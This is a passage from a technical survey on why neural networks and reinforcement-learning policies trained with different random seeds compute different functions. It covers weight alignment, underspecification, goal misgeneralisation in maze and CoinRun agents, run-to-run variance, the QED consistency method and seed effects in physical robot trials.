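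Most of this evidence concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that earlier experiments show only that each pair has some order of hidden units that connects them, not that each network has one order that connects it to all the others at once. This matters when comparing a whole population of networks in one set of coordinates. *Latent States in Neural Networks* approaches this problem practically by describing each hidden unit by its incoming and outgoing weights, computing an average network, matching every seed's units to that average, and repeating the averaging and matching.

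Very wide networks may not need reordering. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* cites work from 2026 in which widening the networks was enough to remove the barrier. The proposed explanation is that the two sets of weights hardly interfere with each other, so the merged network behaves more like an ensemble of both as width increases. If so, two networks can compute different functions even when there is no barrier between them.

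### The cosine after reordering

Two networks can have almost no barrier between them and still have weights that are far apart, even after their units are put in the same order. In *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024), weight matching brought the barriers close to zero in most tests but shortened the distance between the weight vectors by only 7 to 20 per cent.

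These distances allow a rough estimate of the cosine. Two perpendicular vectors of length r are √2 r apart, and two vectors of length r with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) r apart. If reordering shortens the distance by a fraction s, the new cosine is therefore

c = 1 − (1 − s)²

| Data and network | Rise in loss at the midpoint, after reordering | Reduction in distance | Estimated cosine after reordering |
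|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 0.035 | 6.6% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.167 | 7.0% | 0.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), fully connected | −0.183 | 17.9% | 0.33 |
| MNIST (digits), fully connected | −0.033 | 20.3% | 0.36 |

A negative rise means the merged network had a lower loss than the originals. The estimates assume that the vectors had equal lengths and were perpendicular at the start. If the cosine started above zero, for example because some weights began at fixed values, the final figure would be somewhat higher. Part of the increase may also come from the search itself, because even for random weights, the best of many orders will on average have a higher cosine than an order picked at random.

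So the networks in each of the two CIFAR-10 pairs were probably still more than 80 degrees apart when their average worked about as well as they did. Ito and colleagues explain this by splitting each layer's weight matrix into simple components, each of which turns one input pattern into one output pattern with a certain strength. The strengths were nearly the same in networks trained with different seeds, and weight matching mainly aligned the strongest components, which influence the output most. The many weak components remained unaligned. They keep the cosine low because they add to the length of the weight vector, but they have little effect on what the network does.

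### The difference that remains

Reordering the units of a network doesn't change its outputs, so if two classifiers disagreed on 8 per cent of images before alignment, they will disagree on the same 8 per cent afterwards. Alignment only removes the part of the distance in weight space that is unrelated to function.

Experiments show that networks can still compute different functions after they are aligned. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, each 16 times the usual width, and aligned them in 50 pairs. The networks' mean accuracy was about 95.0 per cent. Averaging the class scores of the two networks in each pair raised this to 95.8 per cent, which could not have happened if both had computed the same function. Earlier in training, the gain was larger, from 90.0 to 92.4 per cent.

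Kiss and colleagues also moved one network's weights a tenth of the way towards those of its aligned partner. This changed about 120 of 10,000 answers and raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. A move of the same size in a random direction did not raise accuracy, so the partner's weights carried useful information. But the new answers were barely more similar to the partner's than to those of an unrelated third network. So we should not expect a policy with averaged weights to behave like a compromise between the two originals.

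Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks, one trained mostly on examples from the first half of CIFAR-100's classes and the other mostly on examples from the second half. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy, and it did not match an ensemble of the two. Two networks can evidently be similar enough to merge even when each has learned things that the other hasn't.

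### Alignment of policies

Robotics researchers have used alignment mainly as a step in merging policies. *Renaissance Robot* (2022) combines policies trained by reinforcement learning in different domains, and attributes a simpler method's failure to the lack of alignment between the policies' weight vectors. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) also aligns networks before averaging them. Both aim to produce a single policy that performs well, not to determine whether two policies trained on the same task compute the same function.

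The results from classifiers may not carry over to control policies. Policies often have narrow layers, and the classifiers whose barriers tend to remain after alignment are the narrow ones. A policy's barrier would also have to be measured as a drop in return along the line between two weight vectors. A merged policy could choose nearly correct actions in every recorded state and still collect a poor return, because small errors can grow over an episode. A proper test would be to train policies on one task with different seeds, align them, and report their cosine, their disagreement and the return at the midpoint.

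### Comparing outputs and hidden activations

Permutation and scaling can't affect disagreement or any other comparison of outputs. A second approach compares the networks' internal representations, the patterns of activity in their hidden units.

Hidden units in two networks need not correspond, so researchers usually compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. For every pair of inputs, they take the dot product of the activity patterns those inputs produce in the first network's hidden layer, and collect the results in a table called a representational similarity matrix. They do the same for the second network and then correlate the two tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure, compares tables of this kind after subtracting averages.

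The two-unit network shows how the measures differ. Each row below compares a changed version with the original, (1, −1, 1, −1), on the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2.

| Change | New function | Cosine of weights | Average difference in output | Correlation of representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the units | x | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| First unit: input weight × 10, output weight ÷ 10 | x | 0.60 | 0 | 0.64 |
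| Flip the sign of the second output weight | \|x\| | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Double all weights | 4x | 1 | 4.5 | 1 |

Only the outputs correctly separate the first two rows, where the function stays the same, from the last two, where it changes. But x and |x| are identical on the inputs 1 and 2, so comparing outputs on those inputs alone would miss the third change. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022) use this dependence on the inputs in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*. They train networks to give different outputs on images of random noise while still classifying real images correctly.

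Counting how often two policies choose different actions can also hide how close each decision was. One policy may give braking a probability of 0.51 and steering 0.49, while another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. If each takes its most probable action, both brake and are counted as agreeing in that state, but a slight change in what they observe is more likely to make the first one steer.

Comparing representations can show that two networks reach the same answer by different internal steps, which comparing outputs alone can't do. But it doesn't show how the later layers use the activity. In the third row of the table, the hidden units respond exactly as before, but the network gives the opposite output for every negative input. Rescaling causes the reverse problem in the second row, where it lowers the correlation to 0.64 without changing the function.

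Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, where the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Training produced six solutions in two families, and representations from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated. They then added a unit from one family to a solution from the other, giving it an output weight of zero so that it couldn't affect the answer. Scaling up this unit's activity made the network's representation resemble those of the family the unit came from. Such changes can make representations nearly uncorrelated between networks that compute exactly the same function, or highly correlated between networks that compute different ones.

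The range of possible correlations grows with the number of hidden units until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the network has at least about as many input values as there are test inputs, which is common with images, the correlation with any reference can approach 1 or −1.

These proofs show what is possible in networks with one hidden layer, but ordinary training may not produce such cases. Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the version of a network with the smallest total squared weights has only one possible representation. In that version, idle units disappear and the remaining features count in proportion to their contribution to the output. Weight decay pushes training towards small weights, so it may make representations more informative in practice, but it doesn't guarantee reaching the minimum.

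## Why do policies that do equally well in training act differently at test time?

Training compares policies only in the situations that occur during training, so it can't distinguish two policies that differ only in other situations. Several cues may carry the same information, some states may never occur, and some choices may have more than one right answer. Small differences can also grow once the policies are running.

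### Redundant cues

Suppose a robot has two sensors that both measure the distance to a target, and the correct motor speed equals that distance. The policy multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results:

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both sensors work throughout training, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Policy A has weights (1, 0) and policy B has weights (0, 1). The cosine similarity of their weights is 0, but they give the same output for every input in training, as does any other policy whose weights add up to 1. Their outputs differ only when a sensor fails and reads zero. In the table below, the target is at distance 5, so the correct speed is always 5.

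| Policy | Weights | Speed, both sensors working | Speed, sensor 2 reads zero | Speed, sensor 1 reads zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Average of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Another perfect solution | (3, −2) | 5 | 15 | −10 |

If sensor 2 fails, policy A is unaffected, policy B stops, and the average policy moves at half the correct speed. The policy in the last row, which did just as well in training, moves at three times the correct speed. If sensor 1 fails instead, it moves backwards.

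The starting weights determine which of these policies training produces. Because the two inputs are equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and a run that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7).

But even when a task has many solutions, changing the training method can lead every run to nearly the same one, whatever its seed. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest at (0.5, 0.5) for pairs that add up to 1. With a little weight decay, every run ends close to (0.5, 0.5), and every copy slows down by about half when either sensor fails.

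### States that training leaves out

The robot could also have a third sensor, a bump detector that reads 0 throughout training. The policy multiplies this reading by a weight, but the result is always 0, so the weight doesn't affect the error and training without weight decay doesn't change it. One run may have started with a weight of 0.4 and another with −0.7. When the detector first reads 1, the first policy speeds up by 0.4 and the second slows down by 0.7.

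Larger networks use the same weights in many states, so training also changes their outputs in states it never includes. The training score doesn't measure how good those outputs are.

In reinforcement learning, a policy's actions determine which states it trains on, so two training runs that develop different behaviors train on different states. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested the consequences on 160 agents that controlled simulated robots. One agent ran for part of an episode, and then a separately trained agent took over. They chose the handover states only from each agent's best episodes, so that a good policy could have continued from them.

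A humanoid robot controlled by agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell in 3.9 per cent of cases when the agents continued from states they had reached themselves. It fell in 81.6 per cent when they took over from PPO agents with other seeds. For SAC, another common algorithm, the rate rose from 0.9 to 38.0 per cent. The robot and the physics were the same throughout, and the original agents rarely fell from these states, so the agents that took over must usually have acted differently.

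Lan and colleagues saw that each agent kept the robot balanced by holding its upper body in a different posture. An agent that took over had to move from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling. They then changed SAC's training so that some episodes started from states the agent had reached earlier in training. In most settings, this cut the failure rate after a handover to less than a third, with no loss of ordinary performance. This supports the idea that a lack of practice in those states caused many of the falls.

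The handovers were artificial, but a slippery floor or a heavier load could also put a robot into states it never had to handle in training.

### Equally good actions

A robot drives towards a box and can pass it on the left or the right, with the same return R either way. If it goes left with probability p, its expected return is

pR + (1 − p)R = R

The result doesn't depend on p, so the reward doesn't favor either side. Training still tends to settle on one, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that happened to come before high returns. A few lucky episodes on the left make the robot go left more often, which gives it more practice there. With another seed, the same thing may happen on the right. Exact ties are rare, but much the same thing happens when random variation between episodes hides a small difference in return.

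Both policies now earn R, and the difference between them matters only if something blocks one of the routes. If the left route is blocked, the robot that always went left has to use a route it has hardly practised. Combining the two policies may not help. If one steers 30 degrees left and the other 30 degrees right, the average of their actions takes the robot straight into the box.

Some algorithms discourage this early commitment by adding a bonus for randomness, so that training maximises R + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy, which is largest when p is one half, and τ sets the size of the bonus. SAC is one of these algorithms, and Lan and colleagues think the bonus probably explains why SAC agents were usually the best at taking over. But even these agents ended up using a small set of successful trajectories.

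### Small differences that grow

Suppose two policies start in the same state and have a 1 per cent chance of choosing different actions at each step. If the steps are independent, the probability that they choose different actions at least once in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the chance per step is 0.1 per cent, the probability is about 18 per cent after 200 steps and 63 per cent after 1,000, the standard episode length for the robots in the handover experiment.

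Real disagreements between policies are not independent from one step to the next. Two driving policies might always agree on dry roads and always disagree on ice. If one episode in a hundred takes place on ice, they disagree on 1 per cent of all steps, but those steps all fall within 1 per cent of episodes.

The calculation also covers only the steps up to the first difference. After that, the policies are in different states, and the 1 per cent figure no longer applies. They may disagree far more often if one of them has reached a state that was missing from its training. Or the difference may not matter, as when two cars change lanes at different moments and then follow the same road.

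Two policies that set a motor's torque will almost certainly differ slightly at the first step, and how far their behaviour diverges depends largely on whether the physics makes that difference grow. In a simple model where each step multiplies the gap between two runs by a fixed factor, a gap of 0.001 grows to about 17 after 200 steps if the factor is 1.05 and practically disappears if it is 0.95. A small error can easily make a two-legged humanoid fall, but the simulated four-legged robot Ant is much harder to tip over. When PPO agents took over from one another on Ant, they failed in only 3.5 per cent of cases.

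### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such problems under one name. A training set-up is underspecified if the same network design and data can produce many solutions that score equally well on new data from the training conditions. This is a problem when the solutions behave differently under other conditions, because the score can't be used to choose the right one.

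D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training task and its intended use. An example of such a conflict is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks may have reflected information that wasn't otherwise in the image. If so, a network that ignored them would have scored worse, and we would expect every well-trained copy to rely on them. In an underspecified task, a network without the fault could score just as well, so the fault may appear in some copies and not others.

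A simple example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can learn only this difference from the early data. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the model predicts that about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5 per cent in the second.

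To look for the same problem in large networks, the researchers retrained each one many times with different seeds and confirmed that the copies' ordinary scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, which measure performance under specific changes, and checked how much the copies' results varied. They also checked whether the ordinary score predicted these results and whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

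The table shows some results for 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one. The BiT copies shared a pretrained starting point and differed only in their fine-tuning. Standard deviations are in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy | ResNet-50, standard deviation | BiT, mean accuracy | BiT, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
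| ImageNet, unchanged | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50s varied far more in accuracy on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and a model's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones. The 2.4-point spread on pixelated images is too large to be chance, because with 50,000 test images, random errors would produce a standard deviation of at most √(0.197 × 0.803 / 50,000), or about 0.18 points. For images with altered brightness, the same calculation gives 0.22 points, not far below the observed 0.3, so underspecification can be severe for one kind of change and barely noticeable for another.

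Networks with similar average accuracy can also behave differently on individual inputs. The ResNet-50s were about equally accurate on ObjectNet, yet a typical pair disagreed on 51 per cent of its images, compared with 24.5 per cent of ordinary images from the same classes.

Results from other fields were similarly uneven. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier showed only tentative signs of extra variation for one skin type. The researchers also trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies' ordinary scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but when the sentences mentioned professions, the correlation between a copy's gender associations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

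In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues mathematically analyzed a simplified network with random first-layer weights and constructed a small change to the inputs that tripled its error. The same change hardly affected a second network that had different random weights but scored equally well on ordinary inputs. This result is relevant to anyone who keeps several policies in reserve.

### Can agents with different seeds pursue different goals?

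In reinforcement learning, redundant cues can leave an agent's goal ambiguous. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that remained competent in a new environment but acted as if they were maximising a different reward. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from a failure of ability, in which the agent falls over or gets stuck.

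Researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Other agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

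Langosco and colleagues report that these results were consistent across several seeds. Since the reward didn't determine the goal, something else evidently led the runs to the same one, as weight decay does in the two-sensor example. The researchers suggest that networks tend to learn whichever goal is simpler or gives more frequent rewards.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested the influence of the seed much more thoroughly. They simplified the maze, which cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. They then tested every agent in the same 1,000 mazes, each with two objects. They measured how often the agent reached each object first and how many steps it took, so they could tell whether it was pursuing a different goal or had become less able to navigate.

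Agents that differ only in their random seed can pursue different goals at test time. When agents could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, although several had no clear preference. When the line was green instead, many agents went for the line and others for the gem. Most still navigated competently.

The likely reason is an instance of the two-sensor problem. A computer image stores separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green values. Agents that relied on green would be drawn to the green line, and agents that relied on red would prefer the yellow gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained new agents on plain black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. Their preference between these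 two lines explained 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line, so colour values accounted for much, but not all, of the behaviour.

Rare exceptions turned up in larger samples. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained only ten agents would almost certainly not have seen this behavior. The seed in these experiments set both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the differences between agents.

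Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that training can produce a policy with the wrong goal even if it sometimes penalises that goal. In their main example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Let returns range from 0 to 1, and suppose the cheese is somewhere else in 1 per cent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best may stop at this policy. Now suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 90 per cent of test mazes, and going to the corner reduces the return by more than 0.8 in each of them. The same policy's average return is then more than 0.72 below the best possible.

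The proof shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, by contrast, agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear over quite a large area during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, since these would include the mazes that expose a wrong goal. In their experiments, this made agents more reliable but didn't always work.

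Which goal an agent learns also depends on its earlier training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them on two objects in succession. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, including many they had never seen. The agents followed shape more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow line, so agents don't always favour the same cue. After training on the second object, agents were still drawn to features of the first. Brown and Young used one seed for each training sequence, so their results don't show how much agents with the same history would vary.

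### Is the variation between runs mostly noise?

There is a good argument that differences between training runs are often harmless. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. This spread does not necessarily mean that some seeds are better than others.

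But when Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Their higher scores were mostly due to luck with a particular set of images.

The luck comes from images that some runs get right and others get wrong. Suppose a share εᵢ of runs misclassifies image i, and an error on one image says nothing about errors on the others. The variance in accuracy on n images is then

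(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For CIFAR-10, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost as much as the 0.149 observed. The remaining standard deviation is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points, which estimates how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan's more exact figure is 0.033.

Equally accurate networks can compute different functions. In a related experiment with longer training, networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 per cent of test images. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 caused almost as much disagreement, 5.14 per cent. The runs made about the same number of mistakes, but on different images.

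The argument is weaker under changed conditions. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated the same underlying variation for several sets of test images:

| Test images | Standard deviation after removing sampling noise |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 (new images chosen to resemble the originals) | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R (another shifted set, with many sketch-like images) | 0.181 points |
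| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The differences on the last three sets are real, though still small, and Jordan could not explain why they appear. Runs that did well on one of these sets usually had no advantage on another. The main exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which have many similar images, and even there results on one explained only 14 per cent of the variation in results on the other. So we can't expect one seed to do well under every change, which is a reason to repeat K-shot selection in each new environment.

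Jordan studied only classifiers, but one of the paper's proofs helps show when the argument would apply to policies. The real variation between runs equals the average covariance, across runs, between errors on two randomly chosen inputs. This variation is zero if errors on different inputs are unrelated and large if one property of a network causes errors on many inputs.

Goal misgeneralisation can differ between agents trained with different seeds. Suppose that, across all agents, half the choices in the maze go to the green line and half to the gem. If every choice were an independent coin toss, each agent would choose the line in about 50 per cent of 1,000 mazes, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points between agents. If the seed instead fixed each agent's choice, half the agents would always choose the line and half would always choose the gem, and testing them in more mazes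 wouldn't bring their results closer together. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some agents that mostly chose the line and others that mostly chose the gem, which is far more variation than coin tosses would produce.

Errors within an episode are also related, because one wrong action affects everything that follows. A robot that falls at step 50 loses the reward from all the remaining steps. Sampling noise can't easily explain why Cowling's four copies of SmolVLA failed to start at such different rates. If all four had the same underlying failure rate and the episodes were independent, a chi-squared test suggests that counts this uneven would occur only about once in 700 experiments.

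Policies may differ in quality even without a change of environment. Jordan's main result holds for stable training that runs to completion. When training lasted 4 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 64, the underlying standard deviation was 0.52 points. Fine-tuning the larger version of BERT is notoriously unstable, and the standard deviation there was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. Reinforcement learning can also be unstable, and training for many policies ends while their return is still rising.

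The split test that Jordan used on images would also work for policies. One would run every policy on two separate sets of episodes in the changed environment and check whether the policies that did best on the first set also did better than average on the second.

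## How much do policies from separate training runs differ in practice?

Separate runs of one training method often produce policies that earn similar returns but choose clearly different actions, even in the same environment. Measuring how different they are takes care, because a tiny gap between two policies' actions can produce a huge divergence, and the same policy can score very differently on a physical robot on different days.

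### Measuring the difference

Hussing and colleagues define the behavioural consistency of a training method M as

V(M) = E over runs i, j [ E over states s [ D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s)) ] ]

Here E is an average, πᵢ(·|s) is policy i's probability distribution over actions in state s, and D is any measure of the difference between two such distributions. One trains several policies, compares each pair in many states, and averages the differences. Despite the name, a lower V means more consistent behaviour.

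The states are the ones each method's own policies visit when they run. This keeps the measure close to actual behaviour, but the values for two methods are then computed on different states. A method that always produced the same useless policy would score a perfect 0, so V is only informative alongside the return.

For D, Hussing and colleagues use the KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q it is

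KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

summed over all actions a. It is 0 when p and q are the same and has no upper limit. Swapping p and q can change the result, so they average the two directions.

A policy that controls a motor usually outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and then draws its action from the bell curve with that mean and spread. If two policies have the same σ, the KL divergence between them is

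KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²)

If the mean actions of two Gaussian policies differ by 0.1, the KL divergence between them is 0.01 / 0.0002 = 50 when both have a standard deviation of 0.01, but 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 when both have a standard deviation of 0.1. KL divergence reflects how easily an observer could tell from the actions which policy had chosen them, and this gets harder as the actions become more random.

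A large KL divergence may also have no visible effect. The policies in this study pass each number they draw through tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. If two policies have means of 3 and 4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 before squeezing, the divergence between them is 50, but tanh turns those means into about 0.995 and 0.999, which are practically the same command to a motor.

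### Results on 18 control tasks

Hussing and colleagues trained policies on 18 simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a two-legged walker run, with ten seeds per task. For each task, they ran every trained policy for 20 episodes, pooled the states, and compared all 45 pairs of policies on them.

They did this for two algorithms: SAC with an added normalisation step that stabilises training, and MAD-SAC, which also learns a model of the environment and trains partly on data from that model. Both algorithms earned high returns and showed very large divergence between runs. The paper shows the averages on a chart, but its other figures suggest values around 100. For a body with six motors and equal standard deviations, a divergence of 100 would mean that two policies' mean actions typically differ by about six standard deviations per motor.

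Very precise policies that differ only slightly could still produce such a figure. The three gaits that ordinary MAD-SAC training produced in the simulated cheetah are better evidence that the differences matter, because they are visibly different.

### Making separate runs behave alike

The same study proposes a remedy called QED, short for Q-value expectile disagreement. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is an agent's estimate of the return it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In an idealised version of SAC, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ is the size of the randomness bonus described earlier. Raising τ from low to high moves the agent from nearly always taking the action with the highest Q-value to choosing almost at random.

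Suppose one training run estimates the value of going left at 1.0 and going right at 0.9, while another estimates the reverse. Their estimates for each action differ by only 0.1, but at a low temperature the first policy goes left and the second goes right.

| Temperature | Run 1 goes left | Run 2 goes left | KL divergence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 10 | 20 |
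| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 2 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.005 | 0.2 |

The upper bound comes from a short proof. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two runs' estimates for any action in the state, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be the sums of exp(Q/τ) over all actions. For any action,

log( π₁(a) / π₂(a) ) = (Q₁(a) − Q₂(a))/τ + log(Z₂/Z₁)

The first term is at most Δ/τ. Each part of Z₂ is at most exp(Δ/τ) times the matching part of Z₁, so the second term is also at most Δ/τ. The KL divergence is an average of this log ratio, so it is at most 2Δ/τ. If the temperature is at least Δ/κ, where κ is a tolerance the designer chooses, the divergence is at most 2κ.

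The temperature therefore needs to be high only where the runs disagree. Hussing and colleagues also prove that if two runs share this temperature, their estimates move closer together with every update. The extra randomness then fades, and both runs end up near the best possible policy.

A training run has no access to another run's value estimates, but many algorithms already train two value networks, called critics, to avoid overestimating returns. QED uses the disagreement between these critics as a substitute for disagreement between runs. In each state, it draws eight actions from the current policy, measures the gap between the critics' estimates for each action, and sets the temperature according to a value near the top of the range of gaps. When the critics agree, it falls back to SAC's usual temperature.

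The two critics learn from the same data, so they could agree with each other and still differ from the critics of another run. Hussing and colleagues checked this on their 18 tasks and found that the critics' disagreement early in training accounted for 77 per cent of the variation between tasks in how much the value estimates differed across seeds. The bound doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, since it assumes a finite list of actions and one temperature for both runs.

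QED reduced the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude. With moderate settings, it did so without lowering final return. At the lowest divergence, close to 1, MAD-SAC lost roughly 5 per cent of its return and SAC more than 10 per cent. Learning was also slower, because the agents explore until their critics agree. The variation in return between MAD-SAC runs fell by up to half. It did not fall for SAC, because some SAC runs became unstable and failed to learn.

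The drop in KL divergence could come from added randomness alone, since QED works by adding randomness, and a tenfold increase in σ cuts the KL divergence by a factor of 100 even if the mean actions don't change. So Hussing and colleagues also compared the actions directly. They ran the MAD-SAC policies for 100 steps at a time and added up the distances between their actions, and this total dropped substantially too. More randomness can't explain that drop. If anything, it would increase the distance, since the expected squared gap between two sampled actions is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + 2σ². The change was also visible in the cheetah, where three policies trained with QED all began with the same wide jump.

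Keeping the temperature high throughout training would also make policies more alike, but at the lowest divergence measured, it gave a mean return about 7 per cent below QED's. A small experiment shows how a higher temperature can harm a policy. An agent picks a number between −5 and 5, and the reward peaks at −2 and 2, but its training data contain only choices between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy settled on the peak at −2. At 0.15, it spread over choices for which it had no data, where its value estimates were far too high, and it drifted away from the real rewards.

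QED worked less well on more complex bodies, where the divergence often stayed above 1. Hussing and colleagues consider 1 an important threshold for similar behaviour over many steps. They tested the policies only in their training environments. If ten policies all start with the same jump, they may all fail on a floor where that jump doesn't work, and K-shot selection would then help little.

### Strategies that work only in simulation

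Which training run a policy comes from can matter when it is used on a real robot. In the peg-insertion experiments of *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, some policies learned to drop the peg and grasp it again, which requires precise timing and accurate gripper movements. This strategy worked in simulation, so training did not push those policies toward a safer one.

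The researchers chose among seeds by their success rate under random action noise, which can reverse the ranking from normal episodes. Suppose a policy that drops the peg succeeds in 96 per cent of normal episodes and another that keeps hold of it succeeds in 94 per cent. If noise lowers these rates to 60 and 88 per cent, the second policy is probably the better choice for a real robot.

This is similar to K-shot selection, but the trials run in a noisy simulation instead of the test environment. It avoids wear on the robot and allows thousands of trials per policy, but it helps only if the noise resembles the errors the real robot will make. The researchers say that success under noise correlated well with success on the robot, but they don't give the correlation or the number of seeds.

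The simulated policies were used to train a network that works from camera images. On the real robot, it inserted the peg in 35 of 41 attempts, but only 9 of those successes came without a second grasp or insertion. Without reported results from the same test for policies from rejected seeds, we can't tell how much the choice of seed contributed.

### Seed effects and re-test noise

Trials on a physical robot take time, and results from only a few can easily be misleading. Cowling tested two copies of Diffusion Policy trained with different random seeds. Diffusion Policy is a network that refines random numbers into a sequence of arm movements. Both copies learned from demonstrations with the motionless opening seconds removed. The table shows successes out of ten trials. Where it lists several numbers, Cowling tested the same trained network more than once.

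| Demonstrations | Seed 1 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 4, then 7, then 8 | 3, then 3 |
| 100 | 6 | 0, then 0 |
| 200 | 3 | 7, then 2 |

With 100 demonstrations, the policies trained with seeds 1 and 3 almost certainly had different success rates. The seed 1 policy succeeded in 6 of 10 episodes and the seed 3 policy in none of 20, a gap that would occur less than once in a thousand experiments if both had the same success rate. In the recordings, both policies nearly always missed the ball with their first grasp. After a miss, the seed 1 policy usually tried again and reached the ball in 7 of 10 episodes, while the seed 3 policy reached it in only 2 of 20.

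With 200 demonstrations, seed 3 at first looked much better than seed 1, with 7 successes against 3. Six days later, seed 3 succeeded only twice with the same weights. If its true success rate stayed close to 50 per cent, two such tests would differ by five or more successes about 4 per cent of the time. Cowling compared twelve pairs of tests, so one gap this large could still be chance. Something in the room may also have changed in those six days.

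A robot that succeeds once with the ball in a certain place may well fail there on the next attempt. Across the twelve pairs of tests, 40 of 120 arrangements of the objects had a different outcome the second time, only slightly fewer than the about 44 expected if each episode had been an independent draw at the pair's average success rate.

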